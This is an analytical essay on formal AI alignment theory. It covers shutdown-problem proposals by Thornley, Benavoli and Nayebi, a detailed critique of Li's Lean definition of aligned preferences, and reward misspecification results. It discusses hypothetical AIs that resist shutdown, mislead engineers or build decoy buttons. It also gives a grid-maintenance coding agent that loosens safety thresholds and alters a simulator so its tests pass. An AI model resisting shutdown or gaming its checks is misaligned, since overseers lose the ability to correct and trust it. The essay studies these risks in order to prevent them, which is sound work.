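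A human who reasons perfectly can also lack information. Suppose an alarm makes the engineer think the plan is dangerous, but the robot has seen that the alarm is faulty and can't tell the engineer. The engineer would reasonably stop the plan, so the robot expects to do better by acting without deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either side more information can make the AI defer more or less, so it isn't always a remedy.

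Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty was enough to make an AI accept shutdown. They imagine an AI told to maximise people's internal satisfaction but uncertain what produces it. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Because it is certain of its goal, it wouldn't take a shutdown command as evidence that the goal is wrong. The off-switch game avoids this problem by assuming that the human's decision reveals exactly what the robot is trying to maximise.

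### When an AI cares about the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover more than expected utility maximisers. In the basic situation, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. The agent meets six conditions:

- *Option set independence.* Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
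- *Backward induction.* It predicts what it would do at the next step and evaluates its current actions accordingly.
- *Indifference to attempted manipulation.* It doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button, only about everything else that happens.
- *Indifference to equal swaps.* Moving probability between two equally good lotteries makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity.*
- *Better chances.* It prefers p to q exactly when it prefers a larger chance of p, with q otherwise, to a smaller one.

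If such an agent prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, it will try to prevent a press. Under the third condition, the attempt itself doesn't matter to the agent, so preventing a press differs from leaving the button alone only in making the better result more likely. The agent prefers that, by the condition about better chances. By the same argument, an agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one.

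The agent is therefore safe if it has no preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, but Thornley's next theorem shows that this lack of preference is rare under completeness, transitivity and option set independence. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent with no preference between two options is indifferent, and any small improvement to either option creates a preference.

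In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs, because each short run can tie with only one long run. In the remaining pairs, at least 30, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

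The last theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to 50 now. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down now or after one more step without discoveries. Then it would rather discover nothing now, prevent the shutdown and discover 101 facts at the next step than discover 50 now and shut down. It would give up 50 facts now to prevent the shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

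An obvious response is to violate the third condition by training the AI to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley doubts that developers could verify that the training had worked. An AI that has learned not to block the button might still get another AI to block it, mislead the engineer or build a decoy button. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems describe an AI's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change an AI's preferences because it is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and because an AI that cares about people's wishes will see ignoring a request as worse than never having received one. Thornley argues that an AI might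 not always do what people want, but Thorstad says this is far from showing that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't make catastrophe likely, but they do limit how an AI can meet the requirements. If the AI treats a shutdown request as evidence that it should shut down, its deference depends on its uncertainty and its trust in the human, as in the off-switch game. If it shuts down out of respect for requests, it may try to avoid receiving one.

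### Obedience before the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon make preferences depend on the command. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they describe each act by two components, whether the AI shuts down and what it does about its task. They require preferences about each component to be independent of the other, because an emergency stop should work the same way whatever the task. The utility is then a sum:

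u(shutdown choice, task) = f(shutdown choice) + g(task).

Suppose the AI must obey commands to shut down or continue, no matter how much its tasks are worth. Then f must be higher for the commanded action than for the other, by more than any possible gain in g from disobeying. No fixed f satisfies this for both commands, so f has to depend on the command, for example by adding a bonus for obeying.

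A finite bonus for obeying a shutdown command fails if the AI can have any number of tasks. Suppose each task is worth at most 1 and obeying is worth 5. With three tasks waiting, the AI gains at most 3 by ignoring the command, so it obeys. With six, it could gain up to 6, so it may disobey. Like an infinite penalty, an infinite bonus fails because the AI couldn't tell good work from bad.

The solution is a lexical utility with obedience in the first layer and the tasks in the second. It works for any number of tasks but, like lexical safety, gives up continuity. Learning such a utility from human comparisons is difficult. If the training data omit the shutdown command, the AI learns to favour whichever shutdown choice people preferred more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend hard-coding the first layer and learning only the task utility.

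The main objection, as with lexical safety, is that the second layer almost never matters when outcomes are uncertain. An AI that put its *chance* of obeying future commands above everything else might test its off switch all day to raise that chance from 99.999% to 99.9999%. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that a strict rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive out for coffee. They reply that a shutdown command is clearer than most moral rules and that people can prepare for its consequences, as an airline does by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

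The reply is convincing once someone has given the shutdown command, because obeying is then a single act the AI can choose. But the model assumes the engineer has already decided whether to give the command when the AI acts, so it doesn't cover an AI that talks the engineer out of giving it. The second requirement of Soares and colleagues forbids that kind of persuasion.

### No preference about running longer

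Thornley's proposal drops completeness. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions until the AI shuts down. The AI has preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between those of different lengths. In the example with 36 pairs, the fact-finding agent would have no preference within any pair, however many facts it could discover. It could still prefer five facts to four between trajectories of the same length, which makes it useful.

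An AI that chooses at random when it has no preference need not resist shutdown at random. Suppose that a short run yields five facts, a long run yields ten, and each has a 50% chance. Resisting shutdown raises the chance of a long run to 90% but loses one fact in either case. An ordinary maximiser resists, because its expected number of facts rises from 7.5 to 8.5. Thornley's agent should compare the options separately for each length, as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutting down. Resisting gives it four facts instead of five in a short run, or nine instead of ten in a long one, so it doesn't resist. This protection works only if resisting uses up some resource, which Thornley expects it usually will, even if only time.

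Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins. As Thorstad explains, the researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the run's length, which is highest when all lengths are equally likely. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins an agent collected given the run's length. The trained agents were nearly optimal on both measures.

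Thorstad objects that an agent can meet this definition of usefulness and still lose a great deal. In one example, an agent has two steps but can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent often presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent does so only about half the time. If the longer run offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only about half the time, so the loss can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

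Some such loss is hard to avoid, because the same extra coins would motivate an AI to resist shutdown. How much the loss matters depends on the job. A grid assistant that works in fixed shifts would lose little, but one that has to keep its own server from overheating might neglect the cooling unless its instructions made that part of the task.

### Safety scores in a single sum

Nayebi's construction satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It gives each course of events five scores and adds them up with weights α₁ to α₅, from largest to smallest:

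1. *Deference* is 1 if the AI waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. *Switch access* falls if the AI changes the chance that the off switch will work.
3. *Truthfulness* is 1 if everything the AI says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* falls by up to 1 if the AI changes how well a range of other objectives could be met.
5. *Task* lies between −B and B.

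The weights must be far enough apart for the safety scores to outweigh the task. If B is 1 and every side effect that matters takes off at least half a point, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting then beats acting without approval by 20 points on deference. Acting can gain back at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, low impact and the task, so the AI waits, provided waiting leaves the switch working.

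This AI avoids Thornley's first theorem because its utility depends directly on whether it waited, so it isn't indifferent to attempted manipulation. Nayebi also proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. However, that result assumes that the reward is positive even in catastrophes and that the AI can replace all its later rewards with a higher constant. The weighted sum is also a single utility function, but it rewards different things.

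For a single decision, the chance that the AI acts without approval, lies or has a harmful side effect is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where C is larger when the gaps between the weights are smaller. The planning error is how far the AI's behaviour falls short of the best possible total score. The model error is the largest mistake in the learned total for any course of events. With the weights above, C is 3.2. If each of the five learned scores can be off by 0.01, the total can be off by 0.29, and even with perfect planning the bound on the probability is about 3.7, which is vacuous. A bound of 1% would require each score to be accurate to about 0.00003. Wider gaps improve this by less than a factor of five, because larger weights also magnify errors in the safety scores. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the worst error,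 which is much harder to establish for a learned function.

The theorem for many decisions is much weaker than it looks because it applies only when the discount factor γ, the value of a reward at the next step relative to the same reward now, is small. Three safety margins must each exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total score. One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, while the required weights make the largest score more than 4.5α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/9, which means γ must be below 0.1. The guarantee therefore covers only an AI that would rather discover one fact now than ten at the next step, which is far too impatient for most work.

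Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for manipulation in 2015, because an AI with a reason to manipulate people would look for methods that the penalties didn't cover. Nayebi's low-impact score partly addresses this problem by penalising changes to many objectives instead of specific methods of manipulation. But its protection depends on which objectives the designers choose and how accurately the AI predicts its effects on them.

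An AI that always waits for approval can also do harm if people approve bad plans. Nayebi borrows two conditions from *Human Control* (2023) to guarantee that the human benefits on average. The human must refuse any plan that looks worse than shutdown, and shutting down immediately must not be harmful on average. The second condition could fail for a grid assistant that is halfway through transferring power between lines. In the February 2026 version, Nayebi writes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

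### The price of each proposal

| Proposal | What it drops | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience before the task (Benavoli and colleagues) | Continuity | A tiny change in the chance of obeying outweighs any task | A shutdown command is clear, and people can prepare for its effects |
| Same-length preferences (Thornley) | Completeness | The AI gives up the benefits of running longer | Those benefits are also the motive for resisting |
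| Weighted safety scores (Nayebi) | Indifference to attempted manipulation | The AI may find manipulation that the scores miss | The low-impact score covers many objectives, not a list of tricks |

Each proposal also makes the AI disagree with its user about something. Suppose the engineer would rather have the assistant run for another useful, harmless hour than stop now. Thornley's agent doesn't share that preference, so it can't match even a finite list of the engineer's judgements if the list includes this one. An assistant that puts obedience first shuts down on command even if the engineer pressed the button by accident and would have wanted it to finish restoring power to a hospital. Nayebi's assistant asks for approval of every routine adjustment, although the engineer would rather not be asked.

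An engineer may accept any of these disagreements to get a reliable off switch. But that preference can count as part of agreement only if the designers' list of outcomes includes whether the assistant obeyed.

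## A machine-checked definition of aligned preferences, read line by line

Li's definition of aligned AI preferences doesn't describe an aligned AI, even though it is written in Lean, because Lean can confirm only that the definition is well formed. As written in the paper of 18 May 2025, only an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes qualifies. If we repair the faulty continuity axiom, a grid assistant that ranks a blackout above every other outcome also qualifies, while one that agrees with the engineer about everything doesn't.

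All of Li's code discussed below comes from that version of the paper. Li's GitHub repository can change independently of the paper, so anyone building on the definition should first check whether the repository has the same lines.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file consists mainly of definitions, theorems and axioms. Lean checks every step of a theorem's proof. For a definition, it checks only that the parts fit together, for instance that the formula for expected utility receives a lottery and a utility function. An axiom is a statement that the author declares to be true. Lean doesn't check whether it is, so a proof can rely on a false axiom. Comments and the choice of names don't affect these checks, so Lean would still accept Li's file if the safety clause had a name unrelated to safety.

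This is no problem when people already agree on what the statement should be. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, has a standard one-sentence statement: every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. To check a Lean proof of it, however long, mathematicians would only have to compare that sentence with the few lines of Lean that express it and the definitions those lines use. The computer would check the rest.

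The LessWrong post *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment*, by a developer who works with the proof assistant Coq, describes such a case, in which an alien sends a one-gigabyte proof of the hypothesis. The developer argues that a proof nobody understands is only evidence, and that running it doesn't oblige anyone to believe the result. A commenter asks what could go wrong and suggests that the file might prove some other statement.

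The risk that a formal statement doesn't capture the intended meaning is easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a standard wording to compare it with. A definition of alignment has no standard wording, so this is nearly the whole risk. The post argues that in software generally, specifications that don't match the world do more damage than programs that don't match their specifications.

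### The theorem underneath

The decision theory in Li's paper is much sounder than the definition. The code proves several lemmas about mixtures, including that mixing a lottery with a worse one makes it worse, and shows that two ways of stating independence are equivalent. It also proves the uniqueness clause without using continuity, so the faulty axiom doesn't affect that proof.

To prove existence, Li builds the utility function from tipping points and shows that each outcome is exactly as good as the gamble its utility describes. Li says in an appendix that the Lean excerpt stops there, and outlines the last two steps in English, which are to extend the result from single outcomes to all lotteries and then compare the lotteries. Both steps are standard, and Parsert and Kaliszyk had already carried them out in Isabelle.

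Formalising a proof can expose steps that textbooks skip. Parsert points out one in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, the source file of the Isabelle proof. If two lotteries are equally good, mixing a third lottery with either gives equally good results, whichever side of the mixture the third lottery is on. The axiom covers only one side. Parsert writes that the other case looks trivial but isn't, and that the literature never mentions it.

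The fault in Li's continuity axiom came from an attempt at precision. The axiom requires weights strictly between 0 and 1, whereas the classical version also allows 0 and 1. Li lists this restriction as an advantage because it avoids boundary cases, but when q ties with p, only a boundary weight works.

The axiom can be repaired by applying it only when p ≻ q and q ≻ r. The proof that tipping points exist then needs two extra cases. The tipping point is 1 when q ties with p, and 0 when q ties with r. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

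A standard check would have caught the fault. After proving that the axioms imply a utility function, we can prove the converse, that preferences based on a utility function satisfy the axioms. Li writes that such preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the code checks only independence. Trying to check continuity would have failed for every utility function that isn't constant. The Isabelle proof includes the check for its own continuity axiom, which requires showing that if b lies between a and c, some weighted average of a and c equals b.

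Careful authors can also write empty statements. One theorem in the Isabelle text is meant to show that utility is linear in probabilities. It says that for any lotteries p and q and any weight α, there is a function u with

u(αp + (1 − α)q) = α·u(p) + (1 − α)·u(q).

But nothing connects u to anyone's preferences, so the function that is zero everywhere satisfies the equation. The slip is harmless, because Parsert and Kaliszyk proved the intended result a few lines earlier for the utility function they construct.

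### The structure, field by field

Li's definition is a *structure*, Lean's term for a bundle of data and conditions. Anyone who wants to show that some AI fits it must supply every part, including a proof of each condition. Defining a structure proves nothing by itself, and Lean accepts one even if nothing could ever fit it. This one, `AlignedAIPreferences`, starts from a finite set of outcomes and a label, `isCatastrophic`, that marks some of them as catastrophes. It has these parts:

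| Part | What it supplies or requires |
|---|---|
| Inherited from `PrefRel` | The AI's ranking of lotteries, `pref`, which must satisfy the four axioms as printed |
| `humanPrefs` | Any relation between lotteries, with no conditions on it |
| `deferencePrinciple` | The AI ranks p at least as high as q if the human ranks q above everything that the human ranks p above |
| `safetyConstraint` | For every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery at least as good |
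| `utilityFn` | A number for each outcome |
| `utility_represents` | Expected utility with these numbers reproduces the AI's ranking |

The last two parts exclude no AI that satisfies the axioms, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem already guarantees that such an AI has a suitable utility function. The definition sensibly places no conditions on `humanPrefs`, since people's preferences may violate the axioms. The problems are in the deference and safety clauses.

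**Safety.** The core of the safety clause is

`isCatastrophic x → p.val x > 0 → ∃ q, pref q p`

In words, if x is a catastrophe and p gives it a positive probability, then some lottery q is at least as good as p. Li describes q as "some other lottery" that the AI prefers, but the code doesn't require q to differ from p, and `pref` means "at least as good as". Li proves early in the paper that every lottery is at least as good as itself, so q = p always satisfies the condition.

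The clause is therefore vacuous. The same AIs qualify even if we relabel every outcome as a catastrophe, or none of them. Li writes that the clause establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", but it contains no number other than zero.

The obvious fix is to require q to be strictly better than p. The clause would then be equivalent to the weakest safety demand considered earlier, that no catastrophe is among the AI's best outcomes. Nothing could be strictly better than a certain catastrophe if that catastrophe were among the best outcomes. If no catastrophe is among them, any lottery with some chance of catastrophe has less than the maximum expected utility, so getting a best outcome for certain is strictly better. The earlier assistant that prefers a guaranteed blackout to keeping the old software would still satisfy the revised clause.

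**Deference.** The deference clause says, leaving out the types,

`(∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q`

Let p be a guaranteed blackout and q the new software. The engineer ranks a blackout at least as high as itself and nothing else, and ranks the new software at least as high as a blackout. So q matches or beats everything that p matches or beats. The condition in brackets holds, and the AI must rank the blackout at least as high as the new software.

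Li's English explanation has p and q in the right order, with the AI preferring p if humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, but the code swaps them. Lean can't detect the swap because `humanPrefs` is an arbitrary relation, and only its name and the comments indicate which side the human prefers. Li's explanation rules out reading `humanPrefs p r` as "r is at least as good as p", which would make the clause point in the right direction.

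If a person satisfies all four axioms, the swapped clause means that the AI must either be indifferent between everything or have the person's utilities reversed. This follows from the same argument that turned the deference principle into full agreement. In the second case, the assistant could assign 0 to the new software, 0.02 to the old software and 1 to a blackout.

**Which AIs qualify.** The faulty continuity axiom excludes every AI that has a strict preference, including this assistant. The indifferent AI meets every condition. It ranks every lottery at least as high as every other, which is all that the deference and safety clauses ever require, and a utility of zero for every outcome represents its ranking. It also satisfies the continuity axiom, which applies only where there is a strict preference.

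This works whatever the human wants and whichever outcomes are catastrophic, so a compatibility theorem for Li's structure is true. Its proof would take only a few lines.

The table shows how three assistants fare as we repair the code, assuming the blackout is the only catastrophe. The last column uses strict premises for continuity, swaps p and q in the deference clause, and makes the safety clause strict.

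| Assistant | As printed | Continuity repaired | All three repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between everything | Qualifies | Qualifies | Fails |
| The engineer's utilities | Fails | Fails | Qualifies |
| The engineer's utilities upside down | Fails | Qualifies | Fails |

The order of repairs matters. If we fixed only the safety clause, Lean would still accept the structure, but no AI could satisfy it if even one outcome was catastrophic. The safety clause would require a strict preference that the continuity axiom would forbid.

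Even the fully repaired version is weak. If the human satisfies the four axioms, a suitable AI exists exactly when none of the human's favourite outcomes is a catastrophe, and that AI copies the human's attitude to risk. The engineer's assistant would still recommend the replacement plan, with its 1% chance of a blackout. If the human instead gave the Allais answers by following the score described earlier, the deference clause would force the AI to be indifferent, so no AI could qualify if any outcome were catastrophic.

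### Reward learning and the sample outputs

Li's next listing covers reward models learned from human comparisons. Each model in this code has a utility function and a field called `pref` that ranks lotteries. By default, `pref` ranks them by expected utility. But Lean applies a default only if the user leaves the field blank, and a user can instead enter a ranking unrelated to the utility function.

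Li then declares as an axiom that the model's ranking is complete and transitive if three conditions hold. The dataset must contain at least one comparison, it must never list the same two lotteries in both orders, and the model must agree with every comparison in it.

The axiom is false. A counterexample needs only two different lotteries, p and q, and a dataset with the single comparison "p over q". If the model's `pref` holds from p to q and for no other pair, all three conditions hold, but the ranking isn't complete, because completeness requires p to be at least as good as itself.

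This is worse than a missing proof because anything follows from a contradiction. With this axiom, Lean will accept a proof that 0 = 1, so a proof that depends on the axiom doesn't show that its theorem is true. Theorems that don't use the axiom are unaffected. Readers can check which axioms a theorem depends on with Lean's `#print axioms` command.

If users couldn't change the default, the statement would be true but trivial, because ranking by expected utility is always complete and transitive, whatever the dataset contains. The conditions on the dataset are also weak. According to a comment, one of them excludes cycles, but the code checks only for direct contradictions, so the car buyer's cycle would pass.

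In the main text, Li claims to prove that learned reward models are complete and transitive, and names two theorems, `learned_reward_complete` and `learned_reward_transitive`, but neither appears in the code. In the appendix, Li more accurately describes the claim as an assumption made without proof.

The listing on safe exploration contains a real safety condition, which lets a policy take an action with positive probability only if the action's safety value reaches a threshold. Whoever supplies the policy must prove that it meets this condition. But the safety values can be any numbers, and setting all of them and the threshold to zero makes every action count as safe. The listing also doesn't require the policy to pursue its task well. Li promises "bounded regret" in this part's title (regret is the reward lost by not acting optimally) and mentions a result called `verified_regret_bound`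 in the text, but the code contains no statement about regret.

The last listing is supposed to compute utilities from preferences, but its function returns 0 for every outcome and is marked as a placeholder in a comment. This happens to be correct under the printed axioms, because the only preference they allow is indifference between everything, which a utility of zero everywhere represents. If the continuity axiom were repaired, other preferences would be possible, and the function would be wrong for all of them.

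Li applies the function to four stocks, using another placeholder for the preferences. This placeholder returns "true" for every pair of lotteries, in either order, so it represents the indifferent AI again, and the code would give every stock a utility of 0. In a comment, Li wrongly describes it as always preferring the first option. The sample outputs of 0.85 for Apple, 0.72 for Microsoft and 0.65 for Google appear only in comments, next to commands that Li has disabled, but the appendix treats them as a sign that the code successfully produces utilities.

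The general existence proof couldn't produce such numbers directly either, because it obtains the best outcome and the tipping points with `Classical.choose`, which selects something already proved to exist but gives no way to calculate it. The approach is therefore not constructive in the usual mathematical sense, although Li calls it constructive.

### A corrected definition

A better definition would make the AI's ranking follow from its utility function, so that the four axioms hold automatically and nobody can enter a different ranking. It would also use strict inequalities and set a limit on risk. With Li's definitions of a lottery and expected utility, it could look like this:

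```lean
def Aligned {X : Type} [Fintype X] (u : X → Real)
    (judgements : List (Lottery X × Lottery X))
    (catastrophic : X → Prop)
    (gains : List (X × X)) (limit : Real) : Prop :=
  (∀ j ∈ judgements,
    expectedUtility j.1 u > expectedUtility j.2 u) ∧
  (∀ g ∈ gains, ∀ c, catastrophic c →
    u g.2 > u c ∧
    u g.1 > (1 - limit) * u g.2 + limit * u c)
```

The inputs are the AI's utility function `u`, a list of human judgements with the better lottery first, the catastrophic outcomes, a list of possible gains, and a limit on risk between 0 and 1. Each gain is a pair of outcomes, such as the old software and the new software.

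The first condition requires the AI to share every strict judgement on the list. The second requires that, for each gain and each catastrophe, the AI prefer the better outcome to the catastrophe and refuse to gamble for the gain when the chance of catastrophe equals the limit. It therefore also refuses the same gamble at any higher risk. If the better outcome is the best of all, the AI prefers the gain's starting point to every lottery whose chance of catastrophe is at or above the limit.

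In the grid case, suppose the engineer judges the replacement plan better than doing nothing, and the company sets a limit of 1% for moving from the old software to the new. With utilities of 1 for the new software, t for the old and 0 for a blackout, the engineer's judgement requires t to be below about 0.989, but the limit requires it to be above 0.99, so no utility function satisfies both. If the company raises the limit to 1.5%, t only has to be above 0.985, and an assistant with t = 0.987 qualifies. The indifferent assistant and the one with the engineer's utilities reversed fail in both cases.

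With a 1% limit no suitable AI exists, so a theorem guaranteeing that one exists must include a condition on the inputs. The right condition is compatibility, which means that no weighted combination of the requirements cancels out. Because both lists are finite and every requirement is a strict linear inequality in the utilities, some `u` satisfies `Aligned` exactly when this condition holds. Proving this equivalence in Lean would mean formalising Gordan's theorem, or the nearest-point argument given earlier, for these lists.

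The theorem should also assume that there is at least one judgement, one gain and one catastrophe. If there were no judgements, the first condition would be vacuously true, and if there were no gains or no catastrophes, the second would be too. For example, the conflict in the grid case would disappear if someone forgot to mark the blackout as catastrophic.

### Testing a formal statement

Simple tests would have caught most of the faults in Li's structure. An attempt to prove that the engineer's own utilities qualify would have failed and exposed the reversed deference clause. An attempt to prove that the indifferent AI does not qualify would also have failed. Changing the list of catastrophes would have shown that the list makes no difference. Each test is a short theorem that authors can include in the file, so that Lean rechecks it whenever the definition changes.

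Later work on decision theory in Lean states its assumptions more openly. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) accompanies a paper by Li, Ilia Tsetlin and Fan Wang. It contains no `sorry`, which marks a missing proof in Lean, and it presents its hardest results as conditional theorems, which hold if certain outside mathematical results do. It also reduces one difficult construction to a single extra assumption and proves that this assumption doesn't follow from the basic axioms alone.

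Putting an assumption in a theorem's statement is much safer than declaring it as an axiom, because readers can see it and, if it turns out to be false, only that theorem becomes useless. A file without `sorry` can still be misleading, because an axiom doesn't count as a missing proof and the vacuous safety clause needs neither a `sorry` nor an axiom.

Commenters on *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment* suggest other ways to check that formal work means what it should. One is to have language models translate ordinary claims into formal ones, but the developer replies that this is as hard to trust as a language model's summary of a proof. Another is to list the assumptions each approach to alignment needs and rank the approaches by how realistic those assumptions are. This could be useful for compatibility theorems, which depend heavily on assumptions about human preferences.

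A friend of the developer suggested dividing a million-line proof among a thousand experts to check. The developer guesses that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the computer alone. Li's structure has only six parts, so one reader who tries a few examples can check it in an afternoon.

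## From a proof of existence to a working system

With a 1.5% limit, the grid company could have a correct Lean proof, free of the errors in Li's structure, that a suitable utility function exists. To build an assistant, someone would still have to specify the outcomes and judgements and compute the function. If the judgements come from data, a program has to learn them. Training then has to produce a system that acts on the function, and someone has to check that it does. Formal results exist for all these steps, but the guarantees get weaker as the steps get closer to a running system.

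### Computing the function

A classical proof can show that something exists without identifying it. For example, we can prove that at least two people in a group of 367 share a birthday without knowing which two. A *constructive* proof has to produce the example.

Lean accepts both kinds of proof. It discards proofs when it turns a definition into a runnable program, so a proof that some utility function exists provides no program to run. An author can use an axiom of choice to refer to "the function that exists", as Li did for the tipping points, but Lean then requires the definition to be labeled `noncomputable` and produces no code for it. Real numbers cause a similar problem, because no program can always tell whether two infinite decimals are equal.

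For a finite list of strict demands whose probabilities are rational numbers, linear programming finds suitable utilities whenever they exist. The method assumes that someone can list the outcomes. A network with 50 switches has about 1.1 quadrillion configurations, too many for a table with a separate utility for each. The method also doesn't extend to full agreement with a person. Ten consistent answers can narrow a tipping point to an interval of about 0.001, but no finite number of answers gives its exact value.

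### Specifying what people want

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled human value as depending on a list of attributes. They found conditions under which every objective that omits an attribute is catastrophic, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the grid company has £100 million to divide between new power lines and maintenance, and the value is the two amounts, in millions, multiplied together. An even split is best, with a value of 2,500. An AI that counts only new lines will spend nothing on maintenance, which reduces the value to zero.

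Including both attributes in the objective isn't enough. If the AI's objective is twice the spending on new lines plus the spending on maintenance, each pound it moves from maintenance to new lines improves its score, so it still spends nothing on maintenance. Neth objected in 2026 that the original model covered only objectives that omit attributes, and that simplified objectives that respond to every attribute deserve study too. Cross and colleagues analyse such objectives, focusing on the options where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They show that each of these options scores highest under some objective that rewards every attribute, so in the worst case the AI picks the one people like least.

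In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information an objective must contain to be safe. In their model, the designer's true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The AI receives a proxy reward, which is fixed before the AI learns how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about.

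The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when the AI knows its environment but maximises a reward function chosen without such information. A superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

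Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where the primordial value is much lower. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines. To stay at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [V·log₂(V/v) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here V is the threshold, and v is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. A fully informed AI that tried to achieve a given outcome would succeed with some probability, averaged over possible environments. The highest of these averages across all outcomes is p.

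The factor 1/p appears because the designer has to plan for many situations. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable, and the designer doesn't know which one. The AI will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the achievable group, so the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most groups. It therefore needs about a million times as much information as it would for one group.

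The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger figure, because specifying a single outcome, such as a coding agent's entire future record of prompts and logs, might take terabytes. For the expression in brackets to reach one terabyte at V = 0.5, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

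The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about an almost identical blackout. A second version lets the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would still be huge, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all unachievable. That assumption seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the power stays on and life continues as usual". The AI needs only one achievable outcome in that group, and it could almost always find one. p would then be close to 1, and the bound in the example above would fall to about 4 bits.

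The mechanism is still plausible. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both exploits, but there may be too many others to list.

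Limiting the AI's capabilities, for example by penalizing it for departing from a harmless baseline policy, can avert the catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues prove that with such a penalty, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward is enough for some proxy and some penalty strength to produce better results than the contemporary value. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they perform. But this is another existence theorem, and it doesn't specify how strong the penalty should be. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want after deployment, a case their lower bound doesn't cover.

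### Learning and agreeing on many values

The people who supply the judgements may also disagree about the facts. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models how they could reach agreement by exchanging messages. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and may start with different beliefs. They count as agreeing once any two agents' expected scores for each objective are within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

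Nayebi proves that in some cases N agents with M objectives and a tolerance of ε must exchange at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, however intelligent they are and whatever method of communication they use. Ignoring the constant factor, five agents with ten objectives and a tolerance of 0.001 need about 2,500 bits. With a million objectives, they need about 250 million bits, or 31 megabytes.

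Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of values is astronomical, for example with a separate value for each possible situation. A stronger bound also grows with the number of situations, but it covers only methods of reaching agreement in which each message changes beliefs by a limited factor. For a short list of values and a modest number of situations, the lower bounds are no obstacle.

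Agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement in this model. For realistic agents, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the time needed, but it is too large to be useful. Even for two agents with one objective and very loose tolerances, the limit is more steps than there are atoms in the universe, though they might need fewer.

Rare events are a more practical difficulty. If the agents learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, they need about a million samples to encounter a one-in-a-million situation. Nayebi soundly recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety, but goes too far in inferring that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because the theorem only shows that sampling fails for some beliefs. The grid company can describe a blackout to the engineer and ask for a judgement, without waiting for one to appear in the data.

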